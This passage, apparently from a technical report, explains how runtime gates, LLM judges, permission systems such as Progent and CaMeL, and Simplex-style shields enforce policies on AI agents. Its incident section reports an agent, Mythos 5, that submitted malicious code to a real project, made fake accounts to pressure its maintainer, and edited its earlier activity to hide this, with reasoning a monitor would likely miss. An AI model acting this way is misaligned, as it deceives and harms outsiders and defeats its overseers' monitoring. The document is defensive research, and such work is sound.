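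*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. It requires a monitor to be sound, so that whatever gets through obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. A monitor that halts every program immediately is sound but not transparent. In the paper's framework, where every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any property of single runs that a computer can check. It holds actions back until the sequence so far is acceptable and then releases them together. For example, in a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, it holds back "take" until "pay" arrives.

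This works only if the program can continue without the action's result. An agent that searches an inbox usually needs the results before it can choose its next step. Ligatti and colleagues show that if the monitor must release each acceptable action before it examines the next, even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties, unless something else already restricts what the program can do.

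### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this theory to language-model agents. The running example is an assistant with one tool for sending emails and another for transferring money, under three policies:

- **Personal data:** never email personally identifying information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **Daily cap:** never transfer more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
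- **Revocation:** after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

The gate examines each action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not enlarge the set of policies it can enforce. To enforce revocation, it needs one bit of memory. To enforce the cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day. Suppose the daily cap is £1,000 per recipient and the assistant has already sent Ana £400 today. The gate then allows a transfer of £600 to Ana but blocks one of £700. It needs a clock that the agent cannot tamper with, but no list of possible recipients or amounts, because it can start a new total whenever a new name appears.

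The rule about personal data is harder to enforce. Looking up the recipient is simple, but the gate must also determine whether the text contains personally identifying information. Ray begins by assuming that something evaluates such predicates perfectly.

Under this assumption, a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory and tests are enough to recognize every acceptable history. If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and blocks any action that would make it unacceptable.

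In the other direction, if a policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still have continued acceptably. A transparent gate has to allow each step, because the agent might still be on an acceptable course, so it allows the whole run and is not sound. The second condition holds because a sound and transparent gate allows exactly the acceptable histories, which means its own memory and tests can recognize them.

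No such gate can enforce the policy "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but the gate has to decide at once and cannot take the money back. The gate can enforce the rule if the company requires the confirmation before the payment instead.

Unlike a shield, this gate has no world model. It doesn't need one because the three policies restrict only what the assistant does. Refusing an action never breaks them, so the gate doesn't have to check whether allowing an action now would leave it with no safe option later. In the water tank, by contrast, the level can change whatever the controller does. The rule "the account is never overdrawn" is closer to this case, because other people's withdrawals could break it while the assistant did nothing. A gate for that rule would have to predict those withdrawals.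 The theorem therefore extends gates to an unlimited number of actions, but it does not help with policies about what happens in the world afterwards.

### Checking whether a policy does anything

A company with hundreds of such policies would want to know whether each one blocks anything. For example, a policy that blocks emails only when access is both revoked and not revoked will never block one. Ray proves that no algorithm can determine this for every policy if the policy language includes two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

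The proof relies on two such counters being enough to simulate any program. A policy could simulate one step of a program each time the agent acts, and treat halting as a violation. This policy rules something out only if the program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The gate can still enforce the policy, because it only has to simulate one step per action.

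Caps and revocations avoid the problem. Their counters only go up, and the rules compare them with fixed numbers, never with one another. A checker can treat all totals above £1,000 alike, because the total never comes back down. If transfers are in whole pounds, that leaves 1,002 cases. The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, because if a sequence of transfers breaks Ana's cap, the transfers to Ana alone break it.

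For policies of this kind, Ray shows that the memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with the size of the policy, although the check may still take a long time in the worst case. This class also includes rate limits and rules such as "log in before opening a record".

### When a judge has to decide

In practice, no method can perfectly determine whether an email contains personal information, so the gate has to rely on a judge. A judge is a fallible classifier, often a language model, that decides whether an action has a property stated in ordinary language. It gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks, which are compliant actions that the gate stops.

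The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, describes the best possible trade-off between false blocks and missed violations. For each score, the gate divides the score's likelihood for a violation by its likelihood for a compliant action, then blocks the actions with the highest ratios. Ray uses the lemma to show that if the gate's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes, no other rule based on the same information can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. Combining several judges or giving the judge more context can help only by adding information.

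To check the formulas, Ray uses an artificial judge. Its scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 for compliant actions and on 2.5 for violations, both with a standard deviation of 1. These curves imply the following trade-off for a single action:

| Violations missed | Compliant actions blocked |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

The risk of a violation grows with the number of actions. To keep the chance of any violation in a run of H actions below δ, Ray's method limits the miss rate for each action to δ/H. For a 5% risk over 20 actions, the limit is 0.25% per action, and the artificial judge would block 62% of compliant actions to meet it.

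To set the threshold, engineers have the judge score n known violations and take the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1) · δ/H rounded down. If k is zero, the gate blocks everything. The guarantee holds on average over possible samples, and only if the violations the gate later encounters are statistically interchangeable with those in the sample. It also fails if someone can manipulate what the judge reads, and Ray found that many judges have this weakness.

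Under the formula, limiting the risk to 5% takes at least 19 known violations for a single action and 399 over 20 actions. Limiting it to one in 1,000 over 1,000 actions takes almost a million. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole runs and would need only about 1,000 runs for the same target, but those runs would have to be representative of later ones.

### How well real judges did

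Ray tested 23 judges on texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. The test used 97 user requests as compliant examples and 35 attacker goals as violations. Depending on the judge, a random attacker goal scored higher than a random user request 66% to 86% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better.

At a 5% risk target, every judge's gate blocked everything because the sample was too small. Setting the threshold required at least 19 violations, but only half of the 35 violations went into it, so even a perfect judge's gate would have blocked everything. At a 10% target, the gate using Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests.

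The gate did much better on clearer cases. Ray also wrote 60 tool calls, some of which plainly violated policies like the three above. At a 10% target, the gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, it blocked 58% of compliant calls, and with a half-billion-parameter judge it blocked every call.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, the gate using GPT-4o mini falsely blocked 44% of the harmless tasks at a 10% target and 16% at a 20% target. On InjecAgent, a set of attack instructions, a gate with a 70-billion-parameter judge missed 9% of violations and falsely blocked 6% of compliant instructions at a 20% target, though only 17 instructions were compliant.

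A ready-made safety classifier may not suit the policy either. Llama Guard 3, which is trained to recognize harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in the handwritten set but only 54% of those from AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% on both.

The AgentDojo texts are difficult partly because they leave out who gave the instruction. The same payment can be legitimate if the user asked for it and a violation if a web page did. Ray therefore built 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 116 pairs, while the 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 15 and scored the rest as ties. This suggests that judges need to know where an instruction came from, and that some are too weak to use that information.

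### Blocking changes what the agent does next

Scores collected without a gate cannot show how well a gate will work, because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically as long as nothing is blocked. After a refusal, one does nothing harmful, while the other may propose another violation. A gate must intervene more often in the second system to prevent every violation, but no amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish the two.

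A small model shows that remembering refusals can help a gate. The agent's first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of those proposals are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second one, which gets the same score whether the first score was high or low. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low.

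With the risk per run limited to 5%, a gate that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run. The average rises to 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and whether the proposal is the first or second, and to 1.14 for a gate with a fixed score threshold.

Ray then tested gates in full AgentDojo runs with an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The attacks were prompt injections, instructions hidden in data the agent reads. A judge model scored each tool call before it ran. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge, and the lenient gate used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold.

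| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but this may be partly because it blocked so many calls. If each attack had depended on a single call, a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would have stopped about 35 of the 45 attacks. In the 560 runs with office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The lenient gate's improvement was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks. Gemma-2-9B, tested as a judge on two groups of tasks, did not significantly reduce attacks at any of the three thresholds tested.

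All of these judges are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best gate someone could build today. Better judges would still not remove the feedback. When Ray repeated 389 of the runs with and without the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but five succeeded only with it. Ray attributes those five to refusals that led the agent to act differently. Some may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same setup also varied slightly. With the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it.

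*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that supports the same conclusion. A gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation, because they found other unsafe routes.

### Why no gate can inspect every program

The action "run this program" can contain any other action. To approve it in advance, a gate would have to establish what the program will do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

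No checker can always tell whether a program will email the customer list to an outsider. Given any program M that only performs a calculation, we can write a new program that runs M and then emails the list. The new program sends the email if and only if M finishes, so such a checker could determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The same argument applies to deleting files, transferring money or any other action the new program could take after running M.

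Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all of a computer's states. But one gigabyte of memory has about 2^(8 billion) possible states, which is an extreme case of state explosion.

A gate can still approve some programs despite the theorem. A script that adds up a column of numbers and contains no network commands is easy to check. The agent could also supply a proof with the program. Schneider describes this approach, called proof-carrying code. The gate then only has to check the proof, as with the certificates in guaranteed-safe AI. Now that AI can prove security properties of many open-source libraries, agents may be able to supply such proofs for much of the code they write.

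The gate can also let the program start, then check each attempt it makes to send data or change a file. According to Ligatti and colleagues, monitoring a program while it runs can enforce strictly more properties than analyzing it beforehand. The monitor does not need to predict whether M will finish, because it can block the email if the program tries to send it.

But the rule's definition of "send" has to cover every way of sending data, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". At this level the monitor also handles bytes rather than emails. A program could encrypt the customer list before sending it, and the monitor could not distinguish the result from harmless data. The monitor can therefore enforce "no data leaves this machine" much more easily than "no customer data leaves this machine".

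### Narrowing what the agent can do

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the agent a less powerful language than ordinary code. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, does this to defend against prompt injection. It uses two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted content. A separate program, the interpreter, executes the plan and calls the tools.

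Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat and email him about a 3 p.m. meeting. The plan has three steps: read the chat, extract the address and send the message. An attacker who writes in the chat cannot add a fourth step, because the model that writes the plan never reads the chat. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the attacker can still do harm by manipulating the data, for example by getting the quarantined model to extract the wrong address.

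To limit this, the interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks these labels. It might block a confidential document from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted chat. This check is a stricter substitute for an information-flow rule, and under Schneider's theory monitors can enforce such substitutes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models this method mathematically and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value labeled as trusted. Fides, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses similar labels and can hide selected information from the planning model.

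Because the restricted language excludes arbitrary "while" loops, among other things, Nikolaou and colleagues can also translate a plan into a finite-state model and check it before any tool runs. Their model represents a loop as a free choice between repeating and leaving, which covers every possible number of repetitions but may cause the checker to reject some safe plans. If a plan fails, the checker returns an example of how it could go wrong, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

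Because the checker has the whole plan, it can test requirements that a gate cannot enforce one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an assistant to security analysts, where every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. This is not a safety property, but the checker can reject a plan that has no step for closing the ticket.

Delegating tasks to other agents can reintroduce the vulnerability that CaMeL removes. If one agent copies a value from a tool's output into its instructions for another, an attacker's text may reach the second agent's privileged model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents an interpreter that prevents this by passing such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached. The agents can then enforce a shared policy at each tool call, although the evaluation used only a trivial policy.

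CaMeL's protection depends on writing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. This does not suit a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", where the steps depend on the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of request to illustrate a more flexible permission system, which checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

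A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. In the example, these rules allow only a search for Alice's email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes new rules that let the agent read emails and post to Slack. Before the new rules take effect, an SMT solver checks whether they allow any call that the old ones did not. They do, so someone has to approve them. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. This change needs no approval because it allows no new calls.

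One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if this leads the language model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects the new permission, and the approver can refuse it. Progent formally guarantees that the agent's permissions can never grow without approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The guarantee depends on sound approvals, though, and engineers can configure the system to approve every change automatically.

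Ray's theory helps explain why this design works. A program can check tool names, recipients and amounts exactly, so no judge is needed at the moment of the call, and typical permission rules belong to the class that a checker can analyze. AgentSpec also enforces explicit rules of this kind.

In the Slack example, the final rule fixes the recipient but doesn't restrict the free text of the message, so an injected instruction could make the summary misleading without breaking any rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent does not cover attacks on an agent's text output, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The rules would also allow any other harm they don't cover.

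A tool that runs shell commands brings back the original problem, because its argument is typed only as text, and the text can be a program. A rule could allow only a few fixed commands, but even the command that runs a project's tests will run code of the agent's choosing if the agent wrote the tests. Engineers can run the code on an isolated machine with no network access and let results out only through narrow, typed tools. The agent can then write and test software freely, but somebody still has to decide whether to install it anywhere else.

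## Specification coverage: harms the rules do not name

A gate that enforces its rules perfectly still permits every harm the rules leave out. For shields, this follows from the minimal-interference theorem, because a shield intervenes only to prevent a rule violation. The warehouse shield keeps the cart from crashing but would let it park across a fire exit, because "crashed" is the only state the engineers ruled out.

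Specification coverage is the share of the harms people care about that a specification rules out. Nobody can calculate it, because that would require a complete list of those harms. But engineers can ask why a specification misses a particular harm, since the fix depends on the reason.

### Unlisted harms, missing variables and poor proxies

A gate can miss a harm because nobody wrote a rule against it. Suppose an office agent handles purchase orders under one rule, "never pay before delivery". The agent can still pay the same invoice twice. The gate's model already has a "paid" state, so once somebody thinks of this harm, one more rule prevents it.

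Other harms are on the list, but the model has no variable to express them. For example, the company may want the agent not to reveal a planned merger to suppliers, but the model of an order has only five states, from "requested" to "paid", and none records what a supplier could infer from an unusually large order. Engineers can close this gap only by adding variables, which multiplies the number of states, and finding a way to observe them. The world model sketched for Dalrymple and colleagues' household robot has the same gap because it leaves people out.

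A rule can also measure the wrong thing. Suppose the model counts an order as delivered when the courier's system records a delivery. That record is a proxy for the goods arriving, and it fails if the box is empty. The gate then enforces the written rule correctly, but the company pays for nothing. Hard search makes this worse, as it does with errors in a world model, because the easiest plans that satisfy a proxy often miss its purpose.

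### Altering the model to find missing rules

Hardware engineers have a partial test for incomplete specifications. They use model checkers, programs that determine whether a finite model satisfies a formal rule. A model checker returns an example of the failure if the rule fails, but most stop if it holds. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001) that engineers should be suspicious even when the rule holds, because the specification may not describe everything that matters.

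Their test alters a small part of the model and checks the rules again. If a rule now fails, the specification covers that part. If every rule still holds, that part could have been different without anyone noticing. In the most common version, the alteration flips one true-or-false output q in one state w. For a model K that satisfies the specification φ,

w is q-covered by φ ⇔ K with q flipped in w no longer satisfies φ

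The purchasing agent is small enough to test by hand. Suppose it places the order in the "approved" state, emails the supplier about the delivery date in the "placed" state, and pays in the "delivered" state. Five states and these three outputs give 15 possible flips, which affect the rule "never pay before delivery" as follows.

| Flipped output | Rule fails in | Rule still holds in |
|---|---|---|
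| Pay | Requested, approved, placed | Delivered, paid |
| Place order | – | All five states |
| Email supplier | – | All five states |

Only three of the 15 flips break the rule, but engineers can check the other 12 for harms the rule does not name. The agent pays twice if "pay" is flipped in the "paid" state, and it orders before anyone has approved if "place order" is flipped in the "requested" state. Rules against these two mistakes would raise the count of rule-breaking flips to five. If "pay" is flipped in the "delivered" state, the supplier never gets paid, but shields usually leave finishing the task to the agent. A low count is therefore normal for a shield and does not prove that a rule is missing.

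The test helps much less with the other gaps. No flip makes the agent reveal the merger, because no variable represents what the supplier learns. The test also misses the empty box, because it counts the "placed" state as covered regardless of what "delivered" actually measures. The five flips of "email supplier" show that no rule restricts emails, but they don't show which emails would do harm.

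Even within the model's vocabulary, the result needs interpretation. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, by Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, discusses the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant. If two grants follow a single request, the rule still holds when either one is removed, so neither counts as covered. The engineers may have forgotten a rule that the number of grants should match the number of requests, or the second grant may be a deliberate backup. To distinguish such cases from parts that play no role, the paper assigns each part a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the rule depend on that part. Each of the two grants has a degree of 1/2.

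Alterations that only remove behavior need a different check, because removing behavior cannot break a rule that already holds for everything a system might do. In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003), Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi therefore check whether the rule still has anything to apply to. For example, "Every request is eventually granted" holds trivially in a design that never sends a request. If deleting a behavior makes a rule trivial in this way, the rule concerned that behavior, so the behavior counts as covered.

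Engineers can apply these tests only to what the system controls. They can flip the agent's payments but not the supplier's replies, because the model must already allow for every reply. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman report that the method has found design errors that earlier verification missed. But somebody has to write the model, and the 2001 paper warns that anything missing from the specification has probably escaped the designer's attention too, since the same person often writes both the model and the specification.

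### Measuring harm against doing nothing

One way to avoid listing every dangerous action is to write the rule about its result. Dalrymple gives the example of a limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Such a rule has roughly this form:

P(injured if the AI acts, and not injured if it does nothing) ≤ p

It needs five ingredients:

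- a definition of "injured" in terms of the world model's variables
- the AI controller itself, which the verifier inserts into the model
- a second run of the same model in which the AI does nothing
- the unknowns, such as the weather, which take the same values in both runs
- the limit p

Ammann keeps this kind of bound in the 2026 version of the program. The bound applies to every route to an injury that the world model contains, including routes no human thought of. But someone still has to list the outcomes to be bounded, because a bound on injuries does not cover leaked secrets or lost savings.

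Suppose an AI controls the traffic lights in a town, and the model has 1,000 equally likely scenarios for one pedestrian. The pedestrian gets hurt in 30 of them whatever the AI does, in another 20 only if it does nothing, and in another 5 only if it acts. Acting therefore reduces the pedestrian's risk of injury from 5% to 3.5%. But the AI also causes an injury in 0.5% of scenarios, so a 0.1% limit on the injuries it causes would forbid it to operate. Some people would accept this because they think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to protect them. Others would want the rule to count the 20 injuries prevented.

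An experiment can't measure the 0.5%, because nobody can observe the same pedestrian at the same moment with and without the AI. The town could only compare the total risks, 3.5% with the AI and 5% without it. Those totals are consistent with the AI causing all of the injuries in the 3.5%, or none of them if the same people would have been hurt anyway. The world model therefore has to describe how each injury comes about, and an auditor has to trust that description.

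The bound also depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an AI has balanced a power grid for a month, suddenly stopping may cause a blackout. Suppose the AI keeps running but carelessly cuts off a hospital that would have lost power in that blackout. The bound does not count this harm, because the patients would have suffered either way. Engineers could instead compare the AI with the old control system, but then the model has to include how that system and its operators would have behaved.

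Another problem arises when two agents leak the same confidential file at the same time. The file would have leaked even if one of them had done nothing, so a bound that treats leaks like injuries counts neither agent as having caused harm. The coverage test misses the two grants that back each other up for the same reason. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman solve this problem by defining an event as a cause if the result depends on it in some suitable variation of the facts. Each leak is a cause under this definition because the file would have leaked only through it if the other agent had not leaked it.

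Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), base a definition of harm on this idea. They add an outcome variable to a causal model, assign each outcome a utility, and set a default utility. Roughly, an action harms someone if the outcome's utility is below the default and the action caused that outcome instead of a better one. If the default is the utility of the file staying secret, both agents have done harm.

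Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), object that this definition can count harmless actions as harmful. It compares an action with every alternative the agent had and allows wide choice over which variation of the facts to consider, so it tends toward the worst case. Their own measure uses a single default action, much as ARIA's bound does, which again raises the question of what the default should be. Both approaches replace a list of forbidden actions with a smaller number of value judgments. Those judgments are easier to audit, but a wrong one affects every decision the gate makes.

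### Forbidding by default

A broad rule can prevent harms that nobody named. "Change nothing outside this folder" protects the payroll records and the backups even if the engineers never thought of them. Progent goes further by allowing only the tool calls on a list. Forgetting an entry on a list of forbidden actions lets a harm through, whereas forgetting one on a list of permitted actions blocks something harmless, which is much easier to find because a user will probably complain.

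But every useful permission also covers actions that nobody had in mind, like the misleading Slack message in the Progent example. Engineers can restrict an agent's emails to fixed templates, which works for delivery dates but not for negotiating a price. As an agent becomes more general, it needs more and broader permissions, until the list rules out very little. ARIA avoided much of this difficulty by choosing narrow domains. Dalrymple also wanted the program's specifications to focus on harm arising within the controlled system, such as a blackout on the grid that the AI is balancing.

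### Using AI to write and audit the rules

If AI can produce proofs easily, people can spend more time on the rules. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as machines take over the proving. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help people put their goals into words, including knowledge they have never written down. Other tools are meant to help them audit the result by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

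The software verification researcher Shuvendu Lahiri calls the translation of informal wishes into checkable specifications "intent formalization". Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a customer list. The user might want to keep one copy of each name or to remove every name that appears twice. A tool can write both specifications and find an input on which they differ. It can then ask whether "Ana, Ben, Ana" should become "Ana, Ben" or just "Ben", which the user can answer without reading any logic.

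Such questions resolve ambiguities the tool has detected. They help less when the tool and the user miss the same thing, because the candidate specifications do not differ on that point. Only the user can confirm that a specification matches what they intended, and they will not be asked about something the tool missed.

Having two models work independently might reduce shared mistakes. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language model formalizes eligibility conditions and another writes a program that has to satisfy the formal version. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, then compares the two. The second model can pass by calling the first one's formal definition instead of working out the conditions itself, so the researchers search for this shortcut and don't count such cases as agreement.

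They also use a version of the coverage test, altering the encoded conditions and marking a specification as inadequate if it does not distinguish enough of the altered versions from the original. This can expose a specification that verifies only because it demands too little. But if both models overlooked a condition, no alteration will involve it, because the test alters only encoded conditions.

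Many of the people an agent can harm never see the specification. Dalrymple acknowledged that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications is risky if those specifications ignore some of the people affected. ARIA has therefore planned for stakeholders to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. This is practical for a power grid, where the operator knows who the customers are, but not for an agent on the open internet, because nobody knows in advance who should take part.

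### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave agents a hacking exercise in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

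In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

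All three gaps appear in this case. First, the harm was unlisted. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or exploiting the open internet, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Second, a rule such as "never break out of the sandbox" would have been a poor proxy for "affect nobody outside the exercise". No agent tried to break out, so the rule would have held in all 122 runs. Third, a rule about outsiders would have needed a variable that distinguishes a real maintainer from a character in the exercise.

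Several rules could have stopped the attack, but they differ greatly in what the gate would have had to know.

| Rule | What the gate must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only to listed sites | The destination of each connection | Useless if the project's host is on the list |
| Download, but never post, upload or register | Whether a request changes anything at the other end | A request for a page can carry data out |
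| Use only accounts issued for the test | Which accounts those are | Allows harm through an issued account |
| Act only on people and systems in the exercise | A complete list that the agent cannot edit | Depends on the list being right |
| Never deceive anyone | What is true and what the recipient will believe | Needs a fallible judge |
| Never submit malicious code | What the code will do when it runs | Undecidable in general |

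The first three rules don't mention deception or malicious code, but they would probably have been enough, even without a model of the maintainer. They would also have barely hindered the agents, which needed the internet only for downloads. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind of exercise, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. This case is good evidence for broad rules in a test with one narrow purpose, but a coding agent whose job is to contribute to open-source projects would need the permissions these rules withhold.

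For such an agent, ARIA's bound would have a clear baseline, because the malicious code would not exist if the agent had done nothing. The specification would have to count "the project's users run malicious code" as a harm, and the world model would have to include the maintainer's decision. If the model represents acceptance as possible without giving it a probability, the bound blocks the attack but also blocks most honest contributions, since they too might contain a harmful bug that a reviewer accepts. If the model uses probabilities, someone has to estimate how likely this maintainer is to trust a few fake accounts.

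The gate also could not have relied on the agent's account of who was in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to reconstruct the moment before the malicious submission. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model used as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

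This result gives some support for using a separate judge, because the same model answered a direct question better than it acted. But the judge would have needed good evidence. When asked whether the maintainer was real, all the models tested gave some clearly invalid reasons for doubting it. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid reason the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A judge that reads the agent's reasoning may therefore approve the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say that a monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed a similar incident there, since the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

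An audit before the test might have found the missing rule if it had considered what this model could do. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tried to in 7% and 32% of runs. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model may overcome. A specification that was adequate for one model can therefore leave out harms that a later model can cause.

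Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models also suspected much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

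## What happens after a refusal

When a gate blocks an action, something else has to happen. The deletion loop guarantees a safe alternative, but it has to go through every state. For larger systems, engineers ensure only that the agent has one known way out of whatever situation it gets into.

### Recoverable states

The Simplex architecture has a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor that switches between them. The main controller performs well but has no safety guarantee. The backup is simpler and, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), typically just stops the system. ARIA's plan for a certified backup controller follows this design, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same design for machines that run on large AI models.

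The monitor has to check whether the next state is recoverable, meaning that the backup could keep the system safe from there on. Checking only whether the next state is safe is not enough. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that physical systems have inertia, so by the time danger is one step away it may be too late to avoid it.

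*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, which makes this check while the agent is running. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by the backup policy. If the backup would bring the system to safety, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Suppose a car is moving at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second. At speed v and braking strength b, the car needs a distance of

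v² / 2b

to stop, which is 40 meters here. The shield decides once per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Proposed action | Distance one second later | Braking distance then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | Speed up to 22 m/s | 44 m | 48.4 m | Refuse |
| 65 m | Hold speed | 45 m | 40 m | Permit |
| 45 m | Hold speed | 25 m | 40 m | Refuse |

After the last refusal, the backup applies the brakes and the car stops 5 meters short of the obstacle. A shield that checked only for a collision within the next second would have let the car hold its speed at 45 meters from the obstacle and again at 25 meters, when a crash was already unavoidable.

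The guarantee holds only if the brakes are at least as strong as the model assumes. If the car slows by only 4 meters per second every second on a wet road, it needs 50 meters to stop, and braking at 45 meters is too late. Engineers can put the lower figure into the model, but then the shield makes the car brake at 65 meters even on a dry road.

When disturbances are random, no simulation covers every case. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) therefore simulate many runs of the backup and call a state recoverable if the backup succeeds with high probability. There is also a small chance that the sampled runs are misleading.

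Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe, but Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement. At each step, the backup controller proposes a plan that starts with the main controller's action, and the monitor checks the plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and the action goes ahead. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command of the last plan that passed. The system stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, provided it starts with a safe plan and the monitor and its model are correct. An untrusted AI can therefore write the plans, as with certificates.

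In one simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle, and the monitor kept them at least 1,500 feet apart. F-16s cannot stop in the air, so the researchers suggest that a safe plan for a group of them could be to fly in circles that do not intersect until a person steps in.

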